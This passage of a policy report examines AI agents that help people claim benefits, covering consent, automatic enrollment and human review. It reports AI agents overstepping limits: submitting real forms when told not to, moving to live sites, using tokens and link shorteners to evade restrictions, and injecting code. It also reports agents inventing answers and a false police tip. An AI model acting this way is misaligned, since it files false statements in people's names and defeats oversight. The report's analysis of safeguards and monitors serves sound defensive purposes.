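Kowalczyk, in *Actions, skills and modes*, adds limits on the agent itself, which can choose only from actions its designers have given it. In situations such as planning for retirement, it might switch to a "careful compliance mode", with extra verification, more friction and explanations of the statutory language. A benefit claim would be an obvious use for that mode.

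A government agent could also suggest help that people haven't asked for. Kowalczyk's *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* describes another GDS experiment, in which the agent has a map of government services and puts together a set of tasks for each person. It might offer to help with an application for financial support early on, because the money takes time to arrive. Someone who asks about council housing might learn that they would be better off claiming housing benefit. The experiment runs in a test environment, and some of the services the agent offers don't exist yet.

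Since September 2025, the AI assistant on Ukraine's government services platform, Diia, has been able to order an income certificate for a user who asks for one in the chat. The certificate only repeats information already in official records, and the user makes no new statement and takes on no debt. The service therefore gives little evidence about whether an agent can safely handle a signed claim.

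### Whom a government agent works for

A government-run agent would avoid several problems that are hard to solve under the other views. The agency would know when its own software was acting, so it wouldn't need to detect undeclared agents. Nobody would have to share a password. The agent would earn no commission, and people who can't pay for a private tool could use it.

But the assistant would also belong to the side that decides the claim. This matters especially for jobseekers, who risk a cut in Universal Credit if they break their claimant commitment. Suppose a claimant tells the assistant that he sent no applications last week because his mother was ill. A charity adviser would contact DWP to explain, but DWP, if it could read the conversation, might treat the remark as an admission that he broke his commitment.

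Anthropic says the assistant will handle personal information in line with UK data protection law. The claimant still can't tell from this whether DWP staff can see his chats, since the law allows departments to share personal data when they have a lawful basis. It helps a little that GDS, which runs the pilot, is not part of DWP. Claimants need a plainer promise that nothing they tell the assistant will reach the people who decide or investigate their claim until they choose to send it. If the law requires exceptions, the assistant should explain them before the conversation starts.

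Caseworkers already have this double role, as defenders of a government agent could point out. A SNAP office must help a household obtain proof, and it then decides the case. But people know that a caseworker works for the agency, so they can be careful about what they say. They will probably tell more to a friendly assistant that remembers them from last time.

The agency's interests could also affect what the agent leaves out. A department that needs to save money has little reason to have its agent tell someone unprompted that they could claim more, and a claimant can't notice missing advice. Outside testers could check for this by giving the same invented cases to the government's agent and to experienced welfare advisers, then comparing which benefits each mentions.

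Appeals would be the hardest cases for a government agent. It could explain the deadline and draft a request for DWP to reconsider. But an agent that answers only from official guidance, as GOV.UK Chat does, relies on the department's reading of the law, and the claimant may need to argue that this reading is wrong. For that, they need help from someone independent of the department. A government agent should mention the right to appeal whenever it explains an unfavorable decision, refer the person to independent advice, and let them keep a copy of the conversation. The agency should also keep letting claimants use outside helpers and their software, because otherwise they could have only the department's agent to help them challenge its decisions.

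### Enrollment without an application

Automatic enrollment means the government finds eligible people in its own records and enrolls them unless they refuse. In *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, Don Moynihan, who studies public administration in the United States, summarizes *Automating the Safety Net*, a working paper he wrote on the subject with colleagues.

The best figure in his summary comes from Massachusetts, where new enrollments in health insurance fell by 33 percent when the state suspended automatic enrollment. The effect was about ten times that of gentler measures such as information and assistance, and up to twice that of the state's penalty for going without insurance.

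In this study, the economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner looked at people who had already applied and qualified for free coverage but still had to choose a plan. Before the suspension, the state had chosen one for anyone who didn't. The study therefore measured the effect of one extra step. It shows that even a small step can keep many eligible people out, but it doesn't show how many would gain coverage if nobody had to apply at all.

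Other programs have removed the application for many people. In 2021 the US tax authority used the previous year's returns to send monthly Child Tax Credit payments to tens of millions of families. Summer EBT, which gives families grocery money while schools are closed, uses SNAP and school-meal records to enroll children. A school with enough low-income students can give free meals to every student, so it doesn't need to know who any one child lives with or what their parents earn.

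Medicaid uses a similar method at renewal. Under federal rules, the state must first check its own files and other reliable data to try to confirm that a person still qualifies. If it can, it renews the coverage and sends a notice showing the information it used. The person must correct any errors but otherwise doesn't have to sign or return the notice. If the state can't confirm eligibility this way, it sends a form with the known answers filled in, and the person has at least 30 days to complete it. Moynihan reports that many states greatly improved these renewals after the pandemic, which kept millions of people covered without paperwork.

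The working paper draws on 28 interviews with policy experts, technologists and officials, who explain why automatic enrollment hasn't spread further. Programs define income and households differently, so data collected for one may be useless for another. States lack money and staff to build the systems. In some places counties run the programs, and one expert said that improving automatic Medicaid renewal in California meant making the same change 50 times. The researchers chose people who had promoted automatic enrollment or helped to set it up. The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles, but not of whether the people being enrolled would welcome it.

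### Notice in place of consent

Automatic enrollment changes what control means, because the state doesn't wait for Maria to agree, as it does when she applies. It enrolls her first, tells her afterward, and counts it as agreement if she does nothing.

For many people this is a good trade, since they would otherwise get no help. Maria also hasn't sworn to a figure she never checked. But the notice now has to replace both the review screen and the signature. If it goes to an old address, a mistake in the state's data can continue for months in her name. The notice should therefore list the facts the state relied on and where each one came from, and the state should send it by more than one route.

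She also needs a real chance to refuse. Some people have good reasons to turn down free help. Several of the experts Moynihan and his colleagues interviewed worried that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could get data that agencies had shared in order to enroll people. A family with that fear may want to stay out of the program. But the agencies may already have shared their records by the time they can opt out, so a right to refuse enrollment is weak protection unless it also covers the earlier data sharing.

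A cash payment made automatically from old data can become a debt, whereas Maria probably loses nothing if the state enrolls her in health coverage she doesn't use. This happened to some families with the 2021 Child Tax Credit. The tax authority was working from the previous year's returns, so families whose circumstances had changed could owe part of the money back, although there was protection for those on lower incomes. Automatic payment is therefore safest when the agency has recent data or agrees not to recover overpayments caused by its own mistakes.

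Agencies can also use data to find people who may need help, then ask whether they want it. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) describes a 12-month project that starts in January 2027 and is separate from the GOV.UK pilot. It will explore whether combining records from different public services can show local advisers which young people need help. Trained professionals will make decisions about support, and the partners must agree on data sharing and assess the privacy risks before using any personal information. The same approach could work for benefits. A letter saying "you may qualify for SNAP, and here is what we know so far" would save Maria some work and still let her decide whether to apply.

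### What the state's data could settle for Maria

Federal rules require a signed application and an interview for SNAP, so a state can't simply enroll Maria. It could still use its data to fill in part of her form or to check what her agent entered.

The most useful data would be her wage record. US employers report each worker's pay to the state every quarter, mainly for unemployment insurance, and usually have about a month after the quarter ends to do it. When Maria files on March 3, 2027, the latest full quarter would be October to December 2026. If she averaged $384 a week then, as she did in February, the record would show $4,992 for 13 weeks, or $1,664 a month. That is only $13 more than the $1,651 her four pay stubs give, and far above the $1,238 an agent would get from the latest stub alone.

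The state could ask about that gap, but it shouldn't replace Maria's figure with its own, because the wage record ends two months before she applied and would miss a recent cut in her hours.

| Question in Maria's case | What the state might hold | What that settles |
|---|---|---|
| What did she earn last fall? | Quarterly wage record | Her total reported pay, but not her pay in any one week |
| What does she earn now? | Nothing recent enough | Nothing; she needs her pay stubs |
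| Will her hours change? | Nothing | Nothing; only she or her employer can say |
| Does she mind a neighbor's baby for cash? | Nothing | Nothing; a missing record doesn't mean there was no income |
| How old is her brother? | Perhaps a Medicaid or driver's license record | His age, if the state has matched the right person |
| Do they buy food and cook together? | Nothing | Nothing; a shared address can't show it |

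More frequent data would close part of this gap. With Universal Credit's monthly payroll data, a British claimant with Maria's job wouldn't need to average pay stubs. But if her employer reported the wrong amount, her payment would be based on it, and she would have to spot the mistake. US states could buy more up-to-date pay records from private companies, but then Maria would need a way to see and correct what those companies hold about her.

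It is harder for any database to determine whether Maria's brother counts as part of her SNAP household. Medicaid might have a record of both of them at the same address, but its household test is different, so for now someone has to ask Maria whether they cook together. Congress could remove that question by changing the SNAP rule to match Medicaid's, and several of the experts interviewed for *Automating the Safety Net* favor aligning programs in this way. The change would also affect who qualifies and how much some families get.

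## Do AI agents stop and ask when they should?

Under most of the arrangements described so far, an AI agent would have to recognize that Maria's documents don't show whether she and her brother cook together, ask her, and later avoid clicking "Submit." Propel's test of two consumer agents and a set of mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 both suggest that agents can stop and ask, but that nobody should rely on them to do so.

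### What two agents did with a SNAP form

Propel tested ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork in the first half of 2026. Its staff used new accounts on top-tier plans, turned off memory and personalization, and wrote plain requests like those an ordinary user might type.

Propel first gave ChatGPT and Claude the prompt "Apply for food stamps for me." ChatGPT found the right site, then paused to ask whether the user wanted to sign in. Claude declined, but after a slight rewording it agreed to help fill out an application that the user would submit. Propel liked this distinction between applying for someone and helping them apply. However, Claude did not consistently keep to it, and later ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal statement.

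The full request described an invented woman, Jane Smith, and gave her address, date of birth, phone number and email address. She lived alone, had no job or income, paid $1,000 a month in rent out of savings, and had $5,000 in her checking account. The request ended with an instruction for the agent to fill out the application but not submit it.

Both agents entered most of this correctly and worked out the zip code, which the request had left out. They did worse where the request contained a mistake or didn't cover something on the form.

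| Point in the application | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number with 11 digits (555-0123-1234) | Dropped the last digit without noticing the error | Identified the error, then dropped the last digit |
| Social Security number, not supplied | Wrote that she didn't have one and would provide it later | Stated that she had applied for one but didn't have it yet |
| Paper or electronic notices | Chose paperless as the "eco-friendly" option | Chose paperless, taking it to mean email notifications |
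| Legal statement | Ticked the box | Ticked the box |
| Bank statement with a different balance | Uploaded it without comment | Couldn't upload it, but pointed out the difference |

ChatGPT rightly stopped to confirm the unit number in Jane's address, but it cut her phone number without telling her. Claude's handling of the phone number is more worrying because it had found the problem and still didn't ask. A better model might notice more errors, but that doesn't help Maria unless it also asks her about them. For simple fields, a vendor could make the agent ask with a few lines of ordinary code. For example, if a phone number doesn't have ten digits, the code could stop the agent from continuing until the user corrects it.

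The most serious guesses were about the Social Security number. Propel thinks both agents made up an answer because finishing the job conflicted with staying away from sensitive data. A real applicant who signed that form would have certified a false statement under penalty, and the office might have started asking about her immigration status. Claude also gave contradictory answers about Jane's marital status, even though the request said she was single and both forms offered "Single" as an option.

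Maria does need help like Claude's check of the bank statement. An agent that compares documents with what the user typed could also detect that Maria's latest pay stub shows fewer hours than the other three.

Neither agent finished without help. Claude couldn't operate a dropdown menu on Florida's site, so it tried to fill in the field by injecting JavaScript, code that runs inside the web page. The page froze and staff had to start over. ChatGPT was slow, misclicked and kept repeating the same steps until staff redirected it. Both agents coped well with being paused, interrupted or sent back a page, so a user who was watching could have stepped in.

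These failures also mean that the test barely measured whether agents follow the instruction not to submit, because an agent that never reaches the last page on its own has no real chance to disobey it.

Propel calls the test exploratory, not a proper reproducible evaluation. It doesn't report how many times staff ran each request, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Jane's household was also about as simple as possible, and Maria's would give an agent many more chances to guess.

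Anthropic's documentation now lists newer versions, at every size, of the models behind these products. Newer models can probably manage a dropdown menu, so the finding about slowness is the most likely to be out of date. It is less clear whether they make fewer guesses or stop more often. Some of the models in Anthropic's October disclosure were much more capable than a benefits form requires, and they still went further than they should have.

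### Real forms submitted during Anthropic's tests

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had acted on outside websites in ways the company hadn't intended, during tests and internal use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and that Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

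The case closest to Maria's involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheaper model that had been told to stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, it submitted several times by mistake because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would appear. This error is easy to make because some websites show a summary after the last question, while others file the form as soon as the user clicks past it, and the button may say "Continue" or "Finish". An instruction not to submit works only if the model can identify which click submits. Haiku 4.5 is from an earlier generation, but a charity running a free agent would have good reason to choose a cheap model like it.

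In another test, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, this happened several times in the same evaluation. In an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had already found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

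The practice form was probably a visa application, but this is unconfirmed because Anthropic's report doesn't name the agency, as PJ Media points out. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a State Department official who said an Anthropic testing model had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through a public form. The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the applications were incomplete.

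The year of most of these applications is also uncertain. Aydogan's account, which comes from Axios, puts 19 of them in August and one in May but gives no year. HuffPost Greece places all 20 in 2026, while PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025. 2026 seems more likely, because "August" without a year in a report from October 2026 would normally mean the August just past. The White House says that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. If PJ Media is right, the episode is more worrying, because 19 false applications to a federal department went unnoticed for about 13 months.

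Incomplete visa applications were not processed, but a state has to process even a SNAP application with little information if it meets the legal minimum. A vendor that tested its agent on a state's live website could therefore create work for the benefits office, and perhaps open a case for someone who had never asked for one. States could reduce this risk by giving vendors a practice copy of their forms. The vendor would then have to disconnect the test from the internet so that the agent couldn't open the real site when the copy failed.

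In Maria's case, submitting early could give the state the $1,238 in the draft as her sworn monthly income, and she would have to correct it at the interview.

### The invented police tip

Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page with a tip form, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named there, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

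Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and showed no sign of trying to deceive anyone. That may well be right, but the police could see only a statement that appeared to come from a witness. Similarly, an eligibility worker would read a guess on Maria's form as her own statement.

The instructions for that task prohibited logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention ordinary form submissions. A list of forbidden acts protects the user only from the acts its author thought of, which is a good reason for a mandate to list the permitted acts and block all others.

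Anthropic also did not notify the police until October 7, 81 days after the submission. It had found the tip on September 28, during a review of test transcripts that it began in July. The police called the delay unacceptable. A SNAP office would normally decide a complete application in much less time.

The White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and fix the problems. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the first "action" of the new federal task force on AI. The statement includes no penalties, and it is unclear whether the requirement would cover a benefits agent that filed one woman's application too early.

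All of these incidents come from a developer's own tests or internal work, and none involved someone's benefits agent. We also don't know how many times the models stopped correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Anthropic says that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Applying for benefits also involves many tasks that are impossible at that moment, because the website times out, an upload fails, or the form requires a number that the applicant hasn't supplied. Maria's agent would need to reliably stop when it can't complete a task.

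### Taking away the ability to submit

Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. This matters for anyone who plans to control an agent by restricting it. In one case, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, was trying to identify the place in a photograph using data from a local government's property map. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that the model couldn't click links on web pages as a person can. It found access tokens in a settings file that the map sends to every visitor's browser and used them to query the map's server directly.

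A vendor that disabled only the agent's click on "Submit" could run into the same problem. The click makes the browser send a request to the state's server, and an agent with other tools may be able to send that request itself. Claude's attempt to get past Florida's dropdown menu with JavaScript was a small, harmless example of going around the page's normal controls, but the same kind of code could submit a form.

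The safeguards below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent not to submit | The model recognizes the final step every time | Haiku 4.5 expected another page |
| A monitor that blocks suspicious actions | The monitor recognizes the action before it happens | It may miss a kind of action its designers never saw |
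| Disabling the "Submit" button in the agent's tools | The agent has no other route to the server | Mythos 5 went around its click limits |
| Keeping the agent off the live site | The agent has no connection to the site | Someone or something else must transfer the answers |
| Credentials that don't allow submission | The state's server enforces the limit | Maria shares her own password |

Monitors are the newest of these. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the monitor flags an action, it blocks it from running, ends the task and alerts a human. After the October incidents, Anthropic built further tools to detect and block the behavior it had found. When it replayed the reported cases, the tools stopped all of them. That is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the designers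 already knew those cases. A fairer test would use new cases and also count how often the tools block something harmless. The tools run during most of Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, and Search Engine Journal notes that the report announces no changes to web access in its customer products.

Anthropic also dropped some public tests, moved others offline and heavily restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. It cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It took this step even though it can retrain its own models and is changing their training. A benefits vendor usually can't retrain the model it rents, so it has even less reason to rely on an instruction.

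Few states can yet issue the kind of limited credentials that the fourth view requires, so most vendors would have to use something simpler. The agent could prepare the answers in the vendor's workspace, with no connection to the state's site. Once Maria had approved them, a small conventional program could copy them into the form and stop at the page before the signature. Because this program would do only what its developers had written, it would probably fail and stop if the state redesigned the site. That would delay Maria but wouldn't file anything in her name. An agent driven by a language model is more likely to find a way around the change, which she doesn't want at this point.

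However, someone must write and maintain such a program for each state. A specialist vendor might do that, but the makers of general-purpose agents probably won't, so their customers will have to rely on weaker safeguards.

### Measuring what a lock can't enforce

Withholding the power to submit does nothing about guesses, so vendors also have to measure whether an agent asks when it should.

A good test would give the agent invented applicants whose files deliberately leave a fact unresolved, such as income when a pay stub is missing, or whether a relative shares meals with the applicant. The testers would count how often the agent asked about that fact. They would also include cases where the documents settle the answer and count unnecessary questions, because an agent that asked about every field would never miss an unresolved fact but would be too tedious to use. The testers should score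 what ends up on the form, not just whether the agent notices a problem, since Claude did notice that Jane's phone number was faulty and would have passed a test of noticing alone.

Small tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If an agent asked correctly in all 20 of its test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a failure.

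An agent can also score well on single questions but poorly on whole applications. Suppose Maria's case contains ten open facts and the agent asks about each one 95 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, it will ask about all ten in only about 60 percent of applications like hers. At 99 percent per question, the figure rises to about 90 percent, but a vendor with 10,000 such applicants would still have nearly 1,000 forms with at least one guess that the applicant was never asked about.

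Agents also need testing against hostile instructions hidden in web pages or documents. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. At a rate of 1 percent per attempt, an attacker who could try 20 times, with the same chance each time, would succeed at least once in about 18 percent of cases. Anyone reporting a rate should state how many attempts were allowed and what the attacker was trying to achieve, because getting an agent to mention a product is much less serious than getting it to send Maria's bank statement to a stranger.

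Such text is more likely to appear in search results or on imitation sites than on state benefit websites. In Propel's test, Claude began with a web search, landed on GetCalFresh.org and then moved to California's official site, but it remained confused about which site it was on for the rest of the session. This caused no harm, but an agent with the same confusion could type Maria's details into a convincing copy of the state's website, so a test should include an imitation site.

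Anthropic's models also weakened one of their own protections when no attacker was involved. The company limits how long a web address some of its tools will open, partly to block injection attacks, in which an address carries a command to the website. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get around the limit. A vendor should therefore test the agent with all the tools its customers will have, and test it again whenever the model or the state's website changes.

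## Do people's checks and consent mean what they are taken to mean?

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes guess, so most of the arrangements above rely on a person to catch its mistakes. When Maria presses "approve", the vendor and the state assume she read the answers and agreed to them. Nobody appears to have published a study of benefit applicants checking an AI agent's work. The nearest evidence comes from people completing partly prefilled tax returns and people supervising agents at other tasks.

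### Wrong figures on tax returns

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw gave 554 working people in the UK an invented taxpayer's records and asked them to complete the tax return. Participants kept more money if they declared less tax and escaped an audit. The income field was blank for some participants. For others, it already contained the correct figure, a figure that left out one of two payments, or one that counted a payment twice.

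When the income field was pre-filled with the correct figure, 99 percent of people entered the right income, compared with 75 percent when it was blank. When the pre-filled figure was too high, about 40 percent of participants (35 people) declared too much, and 28 of them had left it unchanged, although it cost them money. When the figure was too low, 43 people declared too little, and 27 of them had left it unchanged. But only 15 of the 43 were honest everywhere else on the form, and most of the others seem to have cheated on purpose.

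The missing payment closely resembles Maria's missing pay stubs. But participants could see the full records and had a financial reason to cheat, so the experiment measured their willingness to correct a wrong figure as much as their ability to notice it. Maria might honestly overlook the same error, and she would face penalties that participants in an online experiment don't.

A box saying "I confirm this is correct" is probably weakest against errors that favor the person ticking it. NIAS's *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* describes an experiment by Wilco van Dijk and colleagues in which some participants had to confirm that each amount was accurate. This improved compliance only when the prefilled return overstated what they owed. In *Less cheating?*, Fochmann, Müller and Overesch (2021) also found that the effects of wrong prefilling were asymmetric.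 If the agent enters Maria's monthly income as $1,238 instead of $1,651, the error may bring her a larger benefit at first.

People may also overlook what the form leaves out. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* reports two online experiments in which people complied less when a prefilled return omitted undocumented income, such as cash tips, than when they completed the return themselves. Compliance rose when the prefilled return included an estimate of that income. An agent shouldn't invent a figure for Maria's babysitting money, but it could ask how much cash she earned last month instead of showing her "Other income: none".

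Omissions can cost the applicant money too. In *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016) found that real Finnish taxpayers with partly prefilled returns reported less income of their own accord, but also claimed fewer of the deductions that weren't prefilled. The data weren't enough to tell which entries were right. Still, the drop in deductions suggests a risk for SNAP, where costs such as rent and childcare can raise the benefit. If the agent leaves out a childcare bill, Maria may not notice.

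Fonseca and Grimshaw also tested three ways to get people to correct the low income figure. Making people tick a box before they could edit the field made accurate returns less common. A permanent message about what most people declared had no clear effect. Showing the same message only when someone entered a low income didn't significantly increase the number of honest returns, but it raised the average declared liability from 49,456 to 55,660 units of the experiment's currency. With a blank form, the average was 58,629.

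Maria's agent should therefore make every answer easy to edit, and its comments should address the particular figure on the screen. For example, it could say, "This assumes 18 hours every week, but your other pay stubs show 22, 30 and 26," which gives her something to check.

### People watching agents work

In the tax experiments, the form was already complete. Some newer studies also let people see how an agent reached its answer, but this helped less than one might expect.

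In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web agent. One task was to calculate how much a family with two adults and two young children would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Like a benefits form, the task required the right household details, the right rates and some arithmetic. The person and the agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

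The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 employees used the old and new displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. Their accuracy was 73 percent with the old display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

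Participants often checked the arithmetic but missed errors elsewhere, which is a problem for the review screen that the first view recommends. Maria could confirm that $288 times 4.3 is about $1,238 without asking where the other three stubs were. Listing unused documents next to the calculation should help, but vendors need to test whether people read the list.

Confidence was also a poor guide to success in *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, a programming language. A coding agent gave them programs, some of which had a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defective programs. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the programs they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the ones they didn't.

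A benefits form can likewise pass all of a website's checks with the wrong income on it, and asking Maria "Are you sure?" would reveal little. Programming skill helped people fix defects more than experience with AI agents, which made no clear difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, although these groups had only seven and six people. These results give some support to having a trained helper check the form.

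A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. If an agent has just warned Maria about a faulty phone number, she may look carefully at the pay question that follows, but perhaps not at one ten screens later.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval request should say. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which would break a restriction the user had set. They approved 55 percent of these unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, and 24 percent when the screen repeated the restriction and spelled out the consequence. With the more detailed screen, they also approved slightly fewer of the safe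 requests (86 percent instead of 92) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16).

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5 percent, and the study was too small to show that the clearer layout did better. Participants faced six unsafe requests out of 12, so they were probably also more alert than someone filling in a form at home. But the better prompt is easy to copy. Instead of "Save income answer?", Maria's agent could write, "This tells the state that you earn $1,238 a month. It uses one of your four pay stubs."

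In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that human supervision helped agents avoid manipulative web pages, such as those with pre-ticked boxes, but narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. A person following the agent's cursor through Maria's application might catch a preselected option for paperless notices and miss the pay figure above it.

### Ninety-seven approvals in 100

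Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in everyday use, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Unlike most prompts to run one more command, a plan gives them something to disagree with.

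Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment where a single approval prompt was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing routine approvals with that check. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose. Their refusal rate shouldn't be used as an estimate for Maria, who has her rent and food at stake. The decline over a session is more relevant, because a long application could tire her in the same way.

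On October 22, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most of its Claude apps for several paid plans. Maria might then see fewer prompts while Claude works on her application. The check looks for risky actions, but it has no way to verify how her brother eats. The published tests concern code, so they don't show whether the check would stop a false statement about income.

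*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that attention is limited, so every routine request leaves less of it for a dangerous one.

In one study, people who set rules in advance, much as Maria does in her mandate, blocked less overreach by an AI assistant than people who approved each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved every action one by one blocked 60 percent of those seven, while people who first set standing rules of "allow", "ask"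 or "never" blocked about 40 percent.

The rules settled very little, because participants chose "ask" for 81 percent of them and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They still reported feeling highly in control. Yan assigned people at random at first but put all later recruits in the rules group, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than a full randomized trial. The study was also a simulation with no real money or data, but its participants resemble benefit applicants more closely than programmers do. A vendor should probably start Maria's mandate with firm bans on signing and changing bank details, because if she has to choose a rule for every act, she may choose "ask" each time.

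### What a better check is worth

The illustrative calculation below assumes that an agent gets 2 percent of fields wrong, that errors are independent, and that a reviewer is equally likely to catch an error in any field. A form counts as clean if it has no errors left after the review.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Clean forms, all 60 fields | Clean forms, 12 eligibility-relevant fields |
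|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 78% |
| Half | 55% | 89% |
| 90 percent | 89% | 98% |

If half of the errors are caught, each field has a 1 percent chance of staying wrong, so the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. Twelve of the fields can change the benefit. Raising the catch rate from half to 90 percent would increase the share of applications with all 12 right from about 89 to 98 percent. Among 10,000 applications, the number with at least one of these 12 fields wrong would fall from about 1,140 to 240.

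If Maria concentrated on 12 fields, catching 90 percent of the errors there and not looking at the other 48, only about 37 percent of forms would be free of errors, fewer than if she had skimmed all 60 and caught half. Concentrating on the 12 is still worthwhile if the remaining errors are harmless, but a wrong phone number isn't, so Maria should still confirm her contact details.

Real errors also come in clusters. An agent that relies on one pay stub may get Maria's hours, pay and employer's address wrong, and if she trusts that stub, she may miss all three errors. Nobody has shown that applicants can catch 90 percent of errors. Still, the results on plans, repeated prompts and explained consequences suggest that a few well-placed review points can work better than many. A vendor could test this by giving people invented applications with planted errors and counting how many they catch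 with each design.

### Three different permissions

When Maria reads the right figure and presses "approve", she may be giving permission to use her information, giving permission to act for her, or making a legal statement of her own. A single approval often has to cover all three, although Marketplace brokers must at least document consent and review separately.

| What Maria gives | What she needs to know first | A specific version | If she changes her mind |
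|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use information | Which records the agent will read, who else gets them, and for how long | "Read these four pay stubs for this SNAP application" | The agent stops reading; deleting copies is a separate step |
| Permission to act | Which steps the agent will take, and which could bind her | "Upload documents until April 2" | The agent stops, but what it has sent stays with the state |
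| A legal statement | The finished answers, the penalties, and the risk of a debt | "The answers on this version of the form are true" | She can refuse before signing; afterward she must send a correction |

She can give the first two in advance, but not the third, so a general agreement that the agent may "complete and certify forms" should never count as her statement.

Each of these should also be a free choice, which is hard for someone who needs the money. UK data protection law defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It also discourages relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, such as with a public authority. A claimant who can't pay the rent without Universal Credit isn't free to refuse DWP's questions, so DWP relies mainly on its legal powers to handle claims rather than on consent. This is more honest than collecting a signature that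 nobody could refuse. DWP must still explain how it uses the information and limit itself to what it needs.

A private vendor doesn't have those powers, but its customers may have nowhere else to go. A good test of whether they consent freely is what happens when they refuse. Maria has a real choice about linking her bank account if she can upload a single statement instead. She has much less choice about letting the vendor train its software on her documents if it won't help her otherwise. UK law counts such a condition against the claim that consent was freely given. It also requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give, so a vendor that collects consent with one tap can't demand a letter to cancel it.

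### Explicit consent in Universal Credit

DWP normally won't discuss a Universal Credit claim with an adviser unless the claimant has given explicit consent. The claimant has to state who the adviser is, what DWP may tell them and why the adviser needs to know. Claimants can give consent in their online journal, by telephone or in person, and can withdraw it at any time. Consent normally lapses when DWP has dealt with the request or, at the latest, at the end of the next monthly assessment period.

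Suppose Amir, who lives in Leeds, writes in his journal on October 5 that Ruth, from a local advice center, can be told why his housing payment fell. If his assessment periods match calendar months, the consent ends by November 30. Ruth can't use it to ask about his health, report a change, or make a statement for him. As permission to share information, it is specific and easy to understand, but a long dispute can outlast it, so Amir may have to renew it while he is already under strain.

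An AI agent that logs in as Amir avoids the rule, because it can read the whole journal without asking DWP for anything. It could also write the consent message itself, leaving DWP with a record of explicit consent that Amir never gave. DWP could prevent this by confirming each new consent outside the journal, for example by calling him.

### Another language, and no screen

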